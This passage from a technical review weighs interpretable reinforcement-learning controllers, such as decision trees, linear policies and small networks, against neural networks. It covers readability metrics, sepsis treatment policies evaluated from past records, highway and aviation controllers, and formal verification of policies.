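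As in the Road Runner trees, the features have no stated meaning, so a participant could answer every question correctly without knowing whether Ms. Pac-Man was chasing a pellet or running from a ghost. Accuracy at tracing therefore measures only whether people can carry out the steps. The unexplained features also don't meet Lipton's separate requirement of decomposability, which is that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.

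None of the three studies asked anyone to find a mistake, which is a serious gap because the main reason for wanting a readable controller is to review it before it runs. A participant who correctly traces a faulty tree reproduces the fault and still gets full marks. The mountain-car program with its actions swapped and Cichocki's bad pole-balancing tree suggest that reviewing is much harder than tracing.

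*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey with questions closer to those a reviewer would ask. Besides multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, it included questions about how the formula behaves when one variable changes within an interval. For a lunar lander, a similar question would be whether the main engine keeps firing as the craft descends from one height to another at a fixed speed. To answer that from a decision tree, a reader has to compare several paths. The studies of control policies did not include questions like this.

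### Scoring policies without human readers

User studies are expensive, and each of these covered only a few policies. Kohler and colleagues therefore looked for measurements that a computer could make on many policies at once. They chose one for each of Lipton's standards: the time taken to compute an action, and the length of the whole policy in bytes. The procedure had four steps:

1. Take trained neural networks from a public collection to serve as teachers for 16 tasks.
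2. Distil them into policies of 15 classes: linear policies, five sizes of axis-aligned tree, five sizes of oblique tree and four sizes of small neural network. Repeated runs produced about 40,000 policies, of which some 35,000 were for classic control tasks, 5,000 for MuJoCo robots and 400 for Atari games.
3. For each task, keep the policy with the best return in each class and rewrite it as plain Python, with every multiplication and comparison spelled out.
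4. Run each program 100 more times on the same processor, and record its return, its time per action and its length.

Rewriting the policies matters because software libraries hide how much computation each policy does. With a standard library, a program can call a linear policy or a large tree with the same short command, and the library may do many multiplications at once. Before the rewriting, policies of the same class got almost the same readability scores even when one had many times more parameters than another.

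In Python, the linear policy for mountain car printed near the start takes about ten lines and 14 operations: six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons. A balanced tree with 64 leaves takes only six comparisons to reach an action but fills about 190 lines. On the two measurements, the tree should score better than the linear policy for time but worse for length.

Kohler and colleagues also found that the ranking of trees and networks could reverse depending on the measure. Trees were more readable than networks when measured by time per action, but a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by length. They count this as support for the method because earlier user studies had found trees easier to understand than models built from equations, while Lipton had warned about very deep trees.

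But those user studies mostly concerned classification, and agreement with a general ranking doesn't show that a particular score corresponds to a particular amount of human effort. A processor multiplies 30.830 by −0.02 almost as quickly as it checks whether a number is below zero, but a person takes noticeably longer to do the multiplication. Scores based on length can also be misleading, because replacing the label "s[1]" with "velocity" makes a program longer and worsens its score, although most people would find it easier to read.

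Proofs about a network's behaviour took far longer when its readability score was worse, so the scores do track one practical benefit. Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random questions per task of the form "can a state in this range lead to an action in that range?" and gave them to software that can prove the answer is no. For example, an engineer might ask whether a lander close to the ground could ever push itself downwards. They tested only networks, because proofs about trees need different software and the times would not have been comparable.

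### What simplicity cost

The distilled policies nearly always matched their teachers on the classic control tasks, but on average they did not match them on the MuJoCo robots or the Atari games. These averages combine every class of policy, including four-node trees and networks with two units per layer, so they are a poor guide to how well the best readable policy performs on any one robot.

Comparing the best policies in each class is more useful. Some fairly simple ones reached the study's threshold for solving HalfCheetah, but that threshold, 3,000, is only about a sixth of the TD7 network's return. On Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 state variables, no policy of any class reached the threshold.

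No class of policy was best on every task. On the lunar lander, a small neural network offered the best compromise between return and readability, and on Pong a tree did, whichever measurement Kohler and colleagues used. On the lander, simplifying the policy up to a point did not reduce its return. On Pong, the least readable policies did not solve the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise. Another possibility is that the larger networks copied their teachers badly, since the study trained all of them with a library's default method and a fixed limit of 500 iterations.

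To find out which tasks allow simple policies, Kohler and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the readability scores from seven facts about each task. The number of state variables was the most useful predictor, with 81% of the total importance for time per action and 36% for length. For length, the gap between the teacher's return and the solved threshold came second, at 17%. When the gap is wide, a policy can earn much less return than the teacher and still solve the task.

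Part of the 81% probably comes from the measurement itself. Linear policies, oblique trees and networks multiply every state variable by a weight, so more variables mean more time per action even if the task is easy. With only 16 tasks, the effect of having many variables is also hard to separate from that of being an Atari game, since three of the four games have at least 180 variables and no other task has more than 24.

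The number of actions accounted for only 1% to 2% of the importance, which is surprising because a tree needs many leaves to control several motors. But the study counted Seaquest's 18 discrete choices and HalfCheetah's six continuous torques on the same scale, so this figure doesn't show that trees handle continuous outputs easily.

### From eight leaves to 1,872 parameters

The table compares policies from the earlier sections by both of Lipton's standards. The counts for one action assume balanced trees, except for SYMPOL, where seven is the maximum.

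| Policy | To work out one action | To read the whole policy | Study with human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMDT tree, 8 leaves | 3 tests | 7 tests, 8 leaves | None known |
| ICCT for Interstate 94, 2 to 8 leaves | 1 to 3 tests, 2 short formulas | 15 to 69 parameters | Tracing only |
| ICCT with fixed actions for the lander, 32 leaves | 5 tests | 31 tests, 32 leaves | None known |
| SYMPOL tree, about 50 nodes | up to 7 tests | about 25 tests, 25 leaves | None known |
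| Linear policy for HalfCheetah | 102 weights | 102 weights | None known |
| Distilled tree, 1,024 leaves | 10 tests | 1,023 tests, 1,024 leaves | None known |
| SMOSE for HalfCheetah | 360 parameters | 1,872 parameters | None known |

The studies with people covered only the small end of this range. Participants could trace single actions through ICCTs that probably had no more than eight leaves for the interstate task and 16 for the ring-road task. They could also trace a cart-pole tree quickly, though Silva and colleagues don't show how accurately.

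People could probably trace the larger trees too, since ten tests are not many more than three. If a reader makes a mistake on one step in every hundred, they would follow a path of three tests correctly 97% of the time and a path of ten tests 90% of the time. SMOSE uses 252 weights to compute one HalfCheetah action, even without the parameters that only add noise during training, and the same reader would get all of them right about 8% of the time. A calculator would reduce the mistakes, but few people would consider using one to be reading the policy.

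There is no comparable evidence about reading a whole policy, even a small one. Vos and Verwer call their depth-three trees interpretable because, they say, people can easily follow trees of that size. This is plausible for eight leaves, but they didn't test it. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) asked participants to build trees and limited the trees to depth four, or 16 leaves, to reduce the mental effort.

 

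The designers chose the depth limit of four, and it does not reflect a finding about how deep a tree people can follow. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* notes that depth four may be too shallow for other tasks.

A tree's size may not be a good measure of its readability. Ringer and Tokic measured only the number of leaves, but they point out that a larger tree with clear attributes can be easier to read than a smaller one, and they call for user studies to check. Paleja and colleagues likewise say it is unclear how a tree's depth and the number of variables in its formulas relate to its interpretability.

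A more direct test would give engineers trees of 8, 32 and 128 leaves for the same machine, swap the actions of two leaves, and count how many engineers find the fault. A second group would look for a similar fault in a neural network. Both groups would need access to the simulator, because an engineer who can't read a network can still run it and watch what the machine does.

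## Evidence from medicine, aviation, driving and building control

Treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a control problem because each treatment decision affects the patient's next state. Every few hours, a doctor reads the patient's measurements and sets doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Hospitals have recorded thousands of these treatments, so researchers often use sepsis to test learned policies.

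In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025) compared readable policies with neural networks on the records of 11,482 sepsis patients. They fitted decision trees to the doctors' choices to sort patients into groups that received similar treatment. The simplest policy gives each patient the most common treatment in their group. Another version allows the three most common treatments and chooses each about as often as the doctors did.

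A policy scores 100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. The table shows the estimated scores over 50 splits of the data. The deep Q-network and the two methods below it use neural networks.

| Policy | Estimated score | Middle half of the estimates | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual choices | 71.6 | 70.7 to 72.2 | 2,297 |
| Tree, most common treatment | 74.1 | 66.8 to 82.9 | 64 |
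| Tree, three most common treatments | 75.1 | 73.7 to 76.6 | 629 |
| Deep Q-network | 89.3 | 70.9 to 98.9 | 1.7 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 83.0 | 76.3 to 88.2 | 19 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 67.3 | 34.4 to 85.2 | 6.5 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 59.7 to 99.6 | 1.6 |

The doctors' score of 71.6 means that about 86% of patients survived. The deep Q-network's score would mean 95%, which would be a strong argument for using the black box. But by the same method, choosing at random among the 25 combinations of doses would save 99%. (Matsson and colleagues call the scores averages, but an average of 97.9 is impossible if a quarter of the estimates are below 59.7, so they are presumably medians.)

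### Scoring a treatment policy from past records

Nobody can try an untested policy on patients just to see how it scores, so researchers estimate the score from patients whom doctors have already treated. They give the most weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the policy would have done. If π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses treatment a in state s, and μ(a|s) is the probability that the doctors do, then a patient's weight is

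w = π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/μ(a₂|s₂) × …

with one factor for each decision. The policy's estimated score is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes.

Suppose a policy always recommends one treatment, and doctors choose that treatment half the time. The records cover up to 24 hours in four-hour steps, or up to six decisions. A patient gets a weight of 2⁶, or 64, if the doctors agreed with the policy all six times, and zero otherwise. Only about one patient in 64 gets a nonzero weight, or about 36 of the 2,297 in the test set.

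The effective sample size measures this loss. It equals (Σw)² / Σw², so three patients with weights of 100, 1 and 1 count as 1.04 patients. The random policy often picks treatments that doctors rarely use, so the few patients who received them get very large weights. Its score is based on the equivalent of 1.6 patients. Most patients survive, so those one or two probably did too, and the estimate comes out close to 100. The deep Q-network's score is based on the equivalent of 1.7 patients and is no more informative.

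The tree that allows three treatments has much better support, and its estimates are higher than the doctors' score. But its advantage of 3.5 points, or nearly two more survivors per hundred patients, may not be real. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) explains that doctors treat the sickest patients differently for reasons that the records only partly capture. The estimate for a policy that avoids unusual treatments therefore gives little weight to some of the sickest patients, and the policy may look better for that reason alone.

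The same bias can make giving no treatment look best. Patients who receive no drugs are usually less ill, so they die less often. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) notes that a "zero-drug" policy has sometimes scored well against current practice under the same methods researchers use to justify learned policies.

Matsson and colleagues also studied rheumatoid arthritis, where patients see their doctors months apart. The simplest tree policy scored 0.7 and the doctors scored −1.1. This difference corresponds to a disease-activity score about 1.8 points lower under the tree at each stage of treatment. The estimate for the tree used the equivalent of 406 of the 779 patients. The four reinforcement-learning policies scored between −1.8 and 0.0, but each of those estimates used fewer than eight. The data therefore suggest that the tree improves on current practice, but can't show whether it beats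 a neural network.

One comparison in the study avoids the problem because it tests how well each model predicts what doctors did. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100, the trees scored 94.9 for arthritis and a neural network 91.8. For sepsis, the same kind of tree model scored 86.8 and the network 88.1. So trees can predict doctors' behavior about as well as a network can, which is the sort of result Rudin would expect from tables of noisy data. The comparison does not show which policy would keep more patients alive.

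*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) compared neural policies with nearest-neighbour policies, which look up similar past patients. The nearest-neighbour policies scored below the doctors in 7 of 32 cases, and the neural policies did in 12. These scores come from past records. A doctor could inspect the similar patients behind a recommendation, but would need to understand how the method measures similarity before trusting the recommendation.

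### A blood-pressure policy that doctors could question

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, made a policy short enough for doctors to review in full. They started with 15,653 intensive-care stays and 123 variables and looked for groups of similar patients with low blood pressure whom doctors had treated differently. This reduced 102,844 recorded moments to 19 "decision regions". In each region the policy recommends fluids, vasopressors, both or neither, and elsewhere it follows common practice.

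Zhang and colleagues tried three definitions of success, and the resulting policies scored between −0.48 and −0.30, compared with −0.67 for current practice. The effective sample sizes stayed large, at 705 to 785 compared with 1,000 for current practice, because the policies recommend only treatments that doctors already use often. The researchers don't report a score for a neural network on the same task, so their result doesn't show how much worse, if at all, the short policy performs.

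Doctors questioned some of the recommendations. In regions 17 and 18, which contain the patients with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three policies recommend no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients were likely to die whatever the doctors did, so the algorithm estimated little benefit from treating them. A doctor can spot and reject this recommendation because there are only 19 to read. Matsson and colleagues describe a 2017 case in which a neural policy for sepsis recommended lower vasopressor doses than doctors gave to severely ill patients. It was hard to work out why because the policy was a black box.

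### Trees and networks on simulated highways

Driving allows a more direct comparison because researchers can run both kinds of policy in a simulator. Paleja and colleagues modelled a stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan with three entry ramps and three exits. The car has to enter at the first ramp and leave at the last exit, as fast as it safely can. The policy receives 19 numbers, mostly the distances and speeds of nearby cars, and controls acceleration and steering.

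The trees are ICCTs, which have short linear formulas at the leaves. Each policy drove ten test runs, and the table gives the average return and the total number of unsafe events. The simulator prevents crashes by braking, so a "collision" here means braking harder than 10 metres per second squared. An unsafe lane change is an attempt to move into too small a gap or into a lane that doesn't exist.

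| Policy | Parameters | Return | Collisions | Hard braking | Unsafe lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 2 leaves, 1 variable per formula | 15 | 879 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Tree, 2 leaves, 2 variables | 23 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 1 variable | 33 | 859 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 2 variables | 49 | 911 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree, 8 leaves, 1 variable | 69 | 872 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Small network | 46 | 907 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
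| Medium network | 862 | 901 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large network | 71,426 | 897 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The four-leaf tree with two variables per formula had the highest return and no unsafe events. It did at least as well as the best network on every measure, and its policy fits on half a page. The other trees were less safe, and one made 30 unsafe lane changes.

Return was a poor measure of safety. The small network had the second-highest return but made 13 unsafe lane changes, while the medium network had a slightly lower return and made none. Ten runs are also too few to establish that any of these policies is safe. A policy with a 25% chance of causing a collision in each run would still have a 6% chance of completing ten runs without a collision.

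Paleja and colleagues repeated the comparison on a model of Interstate 280 in California, where lanes appear, disappear and split. Two of their six trees, with two and eight leaves, had significantly higher returns than all three networks. Paleja and colleagues did not report counts of unsafe events for this road.

They also demonstrated a tree on real hardware, with 14 small robot cars on a figure-8 track. The tree controlled one car while a screen highlighted the tests and the leaf in use at each moment. No network drove the same track for comparison, so the demonstration shows only that a tree can run a physical car at small scale.

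### Aircraft, heating and drones

In aviation, the main comparison has been between a neural network and a large lookup table. ACAS X, a family of collision-warning systems for aircraft, stores its policy as a table that scores each possible advisory in each situation. Engineers calculate the table from a model of how aircraft move. Anyone can look up a single entry, but the table for unmanned aircraft takes up about two gigabytes, so nobody can read all of it.

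Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and Michael Owen trained neural networks to approximate this table, which cut the storage needed by a factor of about 1,000. In their simulations, the networks also made the system somewhat safer and more efficient. The networks were less transparent than the table, although the table itself was transparent only one entry at a time.

A building's temperature changes slowly and its controller has few actions to choose from, which should suit a decision tree. Zhiyu An, Xianzhong Ding and Wan Du (2024) extracted tree controllers from a learned model of a building's temperature. They report 68% greater energy savings and a 15% greater improvement in comfort than the best earlier learned controller achieved. The earlier controller chose its actions through a partly random search, so the tree's advantage may have come from its consistency as well as its form.

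In drone racing, neural networks lead on real hardware. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported that their drone Swift, flown by a neural network, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The same year, Yunlong Song and colleagues compared networks with optimal control, the usual engineering approach, which plans a path from equations of motion and then follows it. The network flew faster. Song and colleagues attribute this mainly to the network's training objective, which rewarded progress through the gates, while the conventional controller had to stick to its planned path.

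Optimal control is only partly interpretable. Engineers can inspect the equations and the planned path, but at every step the controller solves an optimisation problem that nobody could work through by hand. The result therefore doesn't show how well a short program or a tree with linear leaves would perform at the same speeds.

### Checking a three-leaf tree

Engineers may accept a lower return if they can prove something about the controller. Paleja and colleagues, for example, consider the basic question of what range of outputs the policy can produce if its inputs stay within a given range.

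For a tree, the answer takes one pass through the nodes. Suppose this tree sets a car's acceleration, in metres per second squared, from its speed and the gap to the car ahead:

```
Is the gap below 10 m?
   yes: acceleration = −3
   no:  Is the speed below 20 m/s?
           yes: acceleration = 0.1 × gap − 0.05 × speed
           no:  acceleration = −0.5
```

An engineer wants to know whether the acceleration can exceed 1 when the gap is between 5 and 15 metres and the speed is between 0 and 30 metres per second. Each test cuts this range in two, so every leaf receives a rectangle of possible inputs:

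| Leaf | Gap | Speed | Lowest output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 10 | 0 to 30 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | 10 to 15 | 0 to 20 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 10 to 15 | 20 to 30 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A linear formula always has its highest and lowest values at corners of the rectangle. The second leaf's highest output is 0.1 × 15 − 0.05 × 0 = 1.5, at a gap of 15 and a speed of 0. The check therefore shows that the tree breaks the limit and when it does so. Changing the first weight from 0.1 to 0.06 would lower the maximum to 0.9 and fix the problem.

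The work of checking a tree grows in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of state variables, so a tree with twice as many leaves takes about twice as long. A computer can check a tree with thousands of leaves this way, even though nobody could read it. A large distilled tree may therefore be easy to check without being easy to read.

The same question is much harder for a standard neural network. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network is linear as long as no unit switches between these two modes, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of modes, or about 10⁹⁰. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is quick in every case. But software can often rule out most of the combinations without trying them, and checking a small network may take only seconds.

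Bastani and colleagues timed a related check on policies for the Atari game Pong. The check determined how far the inputs could shift from a given state before the policy changed its action. For a tree with 769 nodes, it took less than three seconds for each of five states. For a neural network, it took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and was still unfinished after an hour for the fifth. Kohler and colleagues object that different software checked the two policies, so the times partly reflect differences between the programs. That is a fair objection to using the times to measure readability, but the times still matter in practice because engineers have to use the software available.

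### Proofs about what the machine will do

Limits on a policy's output don't show that the machine will stay safe, because safety also depends on how the machine responds to that output. A proof that covers a whole run needs equations for the machine as well as the policy.

Bastani and colleagues built a 31-node decision tree to play a simplified Pong in which the ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. The tree scored perfectly in 50 test runs, but a logic solver found a case where it could lose. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. By inspecting the tree, they found the region where it chose a bad action and added one node at the top to choose a safer one. The solver then proved that the repaired policy never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

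The original network did not fail in this case, so copying it into a tree had introduced the fault. But Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network failed in other cases.

One of two cart-pole proofs concerned a decision tree with a single test, trained to move the cart to the right without letting the pole fall. A solver took 1.5 seconds to show that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and under a linear approximation of the cart's motion.

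The other was a proof of stability, meaning that the pole returns to upright after a small disturbance. The original network and the tree copied from it both had perfect returns, because the reward only required the pole not to fall too far, but neither was stable. Bastani and colleagues therefore trained a new tree to imitate a standard engineering controller. The new tree had one test and a linear formula at each of its two leaves.

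To prove that this tree is stable, they looked for a Lyapunov function, which works like the energy of a swinging pendulum that friction is slowing down. It is a function V of the state s that satisfies three conditions:

- V(s) is zero when the pole is upright and the cart is at rest in its target position.
- V(s) is positive in every other state nearby.
- V(s) always decreases as the machine moves.

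If such a function exists, the machine must settle at the target. A solver found one in 3.9 seconds. This function guarantees recovery whenever each of the four state variables is within 0.03 of its target, which for the pole's angle is less than two degrees. The earlier ten-step proof allowed starting values up to 0.05, so some normal starting states fall outside the guaranteed range. The method also analyses only the leaf that contains the upright position, so it proves the stability of a single linear formula, something control engineers could already prove for linear controllers.

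Test runs cannot replace a proof of this kind because they can't rule out an untested starting position that fails. Al-Tamari and Kadour nevertheless write that 50 successful runs prove their distilled pole-balancing tree keeps the pole within bounds. They also report that the pole swings to about 0.5 radians on either side, although a run ends at 0.209 radians, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

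### Black boxes that engineers have checked

Some neural networks can be checked too, and the best-known examples are the collision-avoidance networks. Katz and colleagues tested the 45 networks that approximate the table for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 hidden units. Using their program Reluplex, they proved that 42 of the networks never advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. They also found a case in which one network broke a different rule. Some of the checks took more than a day.

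A day of computing is acceptable for a system that will fly for years. However, these networks were easier to check than most because each takes only five inputs and is small by current standards. The proofs also cover only single advisories, so they do not show that two aircraft following those advisories will never collide.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) checked a larger network using a different method. The policy had four layers of 512 units, but it acted in a model of sepsis with a finite number of patient states. The software can therefore run the network once for each reachable state, record the chosen treatment, and calculate from the resulting list. The calculations showed, for example, that under the policy a patient has a 21.6% chance of surviving without ever receiving fluids or vasopressors.

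The policy's score was optimal in the model, but the analysis suggested that it might be choosing each dose largely from the previous one, without properly accounting for the state of the patient's organs. A doctor reading a small decision tree might have noticed this from the variables it tested. The network's size didn't prevent this analysis, but a robot whose state varies continuously has no finite list of states to work through.

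### The agent that followed the wall

A proof covers only the properties that someone thought to check, but reading a policy may reveal a fault that nobody was looking for. Marton and colleagues give an example with SYMPOL, their method for training small trees directly on a task. In the task, DistShift, an agent on a grid has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved.

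The SYMPOL tree solved the task consistently, with an average return of 0.94 against 0.95 for a neural network. However, the tests at the tree's nodes showed that the agent kept an empty square on its left, which in this grid amounts to following the wall, and avoided stepping into lava. It had not learned to look for the goal, and reached it because the wall happened to lead there.

Marton and colleagues then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck, as they had predicted from reading the tree. The black-box policies also got stuck, but nothing in their returns on the original grid had indicated that they would. After the team retrained SYMPOL on grids with random layouts, the new tree included tests for the goal and solved those grids.

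This is good evidence that an engineer can learn which test to run by reading a policy. It is weaker evidence that reading a policy reveals faults nobody expects, because DistShift was designed to expose this kind of mistake, and Marton and colleagues knew that. An engineer with a black box could also have found the fault by moving the goal, if they had thought to do so.

### When a lower return is a safety cost

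Whether a lower return matters for safety depends on why it is lower. The 1,024-leaf tree for HalfCheetah earns 56% of its teacher's return because it runs more slowly, and its runs always last the full 1,000 steps. A slower warehouse robot would waste time and money. The Walker2d tree's returns vary so widely that it probably falls in some runs, and a robot that falls more often is more dangerous even if its policy is easy to read.

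Average return can hide this difference. A lander that returns 200 every time has the same average as one that returns 280 in four runs out of five and −120 in the fifth, but the second lander crashes in a fifth of its runs. Engineers who are willing to give up some return should therefore check how often and how badly each policy fails, as Paleja and colleagues did on Interstate 94.

In the sepsis studies, return directly reflects patient survival. Each point corresponds to half a percentage point of survival, so a readable policy that really scored ten points lower would result in five more deaths per hundred patients. No doctor should accept that for the sake of a shorter rule. The case for the tree is that nobody has reliably measured the network's advantage, and doctors can at least check the tree's recommendations against what they know.

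For machines that engineers can test thoroughly, the choice depends on how many faults testing misses. Suppose a black box fails in 0.1% of test runs and a readable controller in 0.3%, but the black box has a 5% chance of containing a hidden fault that would make it fail in a further 10% of real runs. The black box's expected failure rate is then 0.1% + 5% × 10%, or 0.6%. The readable controller is safer only if reading it lowers the chance of such a fault from 5% to below 3%, the point at which its expected failure rate would also be 0.6%.

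These figures are invented. The important one is how much reading the controller lowers the chance of a hidden fault, and none of the user studies described earlier measured it. Without that number, an engineer can justify giving up a little measured safety for readability only by judgement, or with a proof that is possible for the readable controller but not for the network.

The time available for a decision also matters. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* argues that a policy should require more evidence the more immediate and irreversible its actions are. A doctor who receives a recommendation every four hours can read the rule behind it and overrule the recommendation, so readability protects the patient each time. A racing drone or a walking robot acts too fast for anyone to do this, so being able to read its policy can't offset a higher failure rate during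 operation.
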